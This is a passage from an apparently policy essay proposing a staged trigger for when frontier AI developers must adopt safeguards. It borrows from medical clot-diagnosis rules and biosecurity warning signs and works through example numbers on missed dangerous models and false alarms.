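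Under Pistillo's second change, a developer whose model plausibly had a listed skill would have to take agreed measures unless it could show in a safety case that the system was safe. The listed skill would trigger the safeguards, and an argument about probability could lift them. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Pistillo concedes that safety cases for AI are still best guesses compared with those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

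Developing a standard may also take too long. An international standard usually takes about three years, and OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity less than three years after publishing its first framework. Pistillo replies that companies could first agree on a partial list through the Frontier Model Forum and let the standards bodies refine it. That seems workable, although companies would then write the first version of their own test.

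Another approach is to watch for signs of danger in the world and tie each to a response. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes how officials used such a trigger in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and did not alert the president.

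Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology:

| Observed sign | Required response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of AI models before deployment |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
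| AI proves to have greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

These signs are closer to actual harm than a quiz score is. But they may come late, since an order for a dangerous sequence shows that someone is already trying to use it. Independent testing before deployment is one of the best ways to detect the first sign, so requiring the testing only after that sign appears makes little sense. Panjabi's triggers would work better as a check on whether a developer's earlier tests missed something.

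### A staged trigger

The sequence below, which no developer has adopted, combines these proposals with the way doctors look for clots. It assumes the same five tests and an action probability of 1%.

1. **Screen.** The developer runs quick tests chosen to fail for different reasons. A single pass, or a test that nobody finished, starts an expert assessment. Three or more passes switch on safeguards immediately.
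2. **Assess.** A team that includes outsiders has a fixed time, say four weeks, to state a range for the probability that the model is dangerous without the safeguards. The team clears the model only if the whole range is below 1%.
3. **Default to safeguards.** If the range includes 1% or the deadline passes, the safeguards apply. Until the team decides, the developer can't release the model without them.
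4. **Revise.** On fixed dates, and never while a model is waiting for a decision, the developer and an outside body recalculate the cut-offs.

The next table applies several triggers to 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the assessment gives a yes or no and that its mistakes are independent of those the tests make. It catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the same accuracy we assumed earlier for an expert investigation.

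| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Assessments that decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two passes | 0.7 | 236 | 0 |
| At least three passes | 5.8 | 52 | 0 |
| Staged, assessing models with two passes | 1.2 | 89 | 189 |
| Staged, assessing models with one or two passes | 0.6 | 163 | 559 |

Assessing only the models with two passes removes more than half of the false alarms that "at least two" would cause, while adding about half a miss. The testing thresholds of 0.3% and 6.5%, worked out earlier for such an investigation, lead to the same rule. A model with one pass has a 0.17% chance of being dangerous, too low to justify the assessment, and a model with three passes has a 31% chance, too high to wait for the assessment.

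The more cautious "any of" screen in the last row misses fewer dangerous models than "at least two" and still causes fewer false alarms, but it requires assessing more than half of all models. The extra work is easier to justify if the tests overlap, because a model that passes one test could then have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If the experts tend to be wrong about the same models as the tests, both staged triggers will do worse than the table suggests.

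Scheduled revision matters because the right cut-off can change even when the tests stay the same. The better classifier described earlier would lower the action probability to about 0.15%. One pass would then be enough to justify safeguards, so the developer should lower the cut-off from two to one.

### Complexity, discretion and constant alarms

People make mistakes with complicated rules. Van Maanen and colleagues report that general practitioners often apply the Wells score incorrectly, which leads to more missed clots and more unnecessary referrals. In response, the YEARS researchers cut the seven items to three but kept the stages. AI developers could likewise start with a short screen that anyone can check and save the harder reasoning for the few models that need it. A staged rule still gives lawyers and managers more steps to dispute than a single count.

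The assessment also depends on judgement, so a team under pressure could state a range of 0.2% to 0.9% when it believed the top was 1.5%. Medicine still leaves room for judgement too, since one of the three YEARS items is the doctor's opinion. In the original study, doctors could see the blood result before giving that opinion. Van Maanen and colleagues recruited most of their patients through an ordering system that made doctors answer the three questions before they got the result. AI assessors could likewise record their estimates before learning what the developer wants to release or how the other assessors have answered.

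Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, so each gives only part of the estimate. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the total towards a convenient answer. The default helps too, because a company gains nothing by delaying the assessment or leaving it vague. But neither measure can show that the final range is right.

The default may also apply to every new model. If all frontier models pass at least one quick test and no team can bring its range below 1%, the trigger never clears a model and the safeguards are in effect permanent. The D-dimer test had a similar problem in older patients, because D-dimer tends to rise with age even without a clot. With the usual cut-off, only 9% of patients over 80 could avoid a scan. Righini and colleagues describe the solution, which was to raise the cut-off with age, for example to 800 for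 someone aged 80. This increased the share to 21% without a missed clot in the validation data. Researchers then tested the new cut-off on 3,346 patients. Of the 331 untreated patients whom only the higher cut-off had cleared, one had a clot within three months.

AI developers can't check a more lenient cut-off against outcomes in this way, so when every model passes, they should look for harder tests before raising the required count. Until then, they could keep a narrow filter for weapons-related requests on every capable model, but pausing development would require stronger evidence than a default provides.
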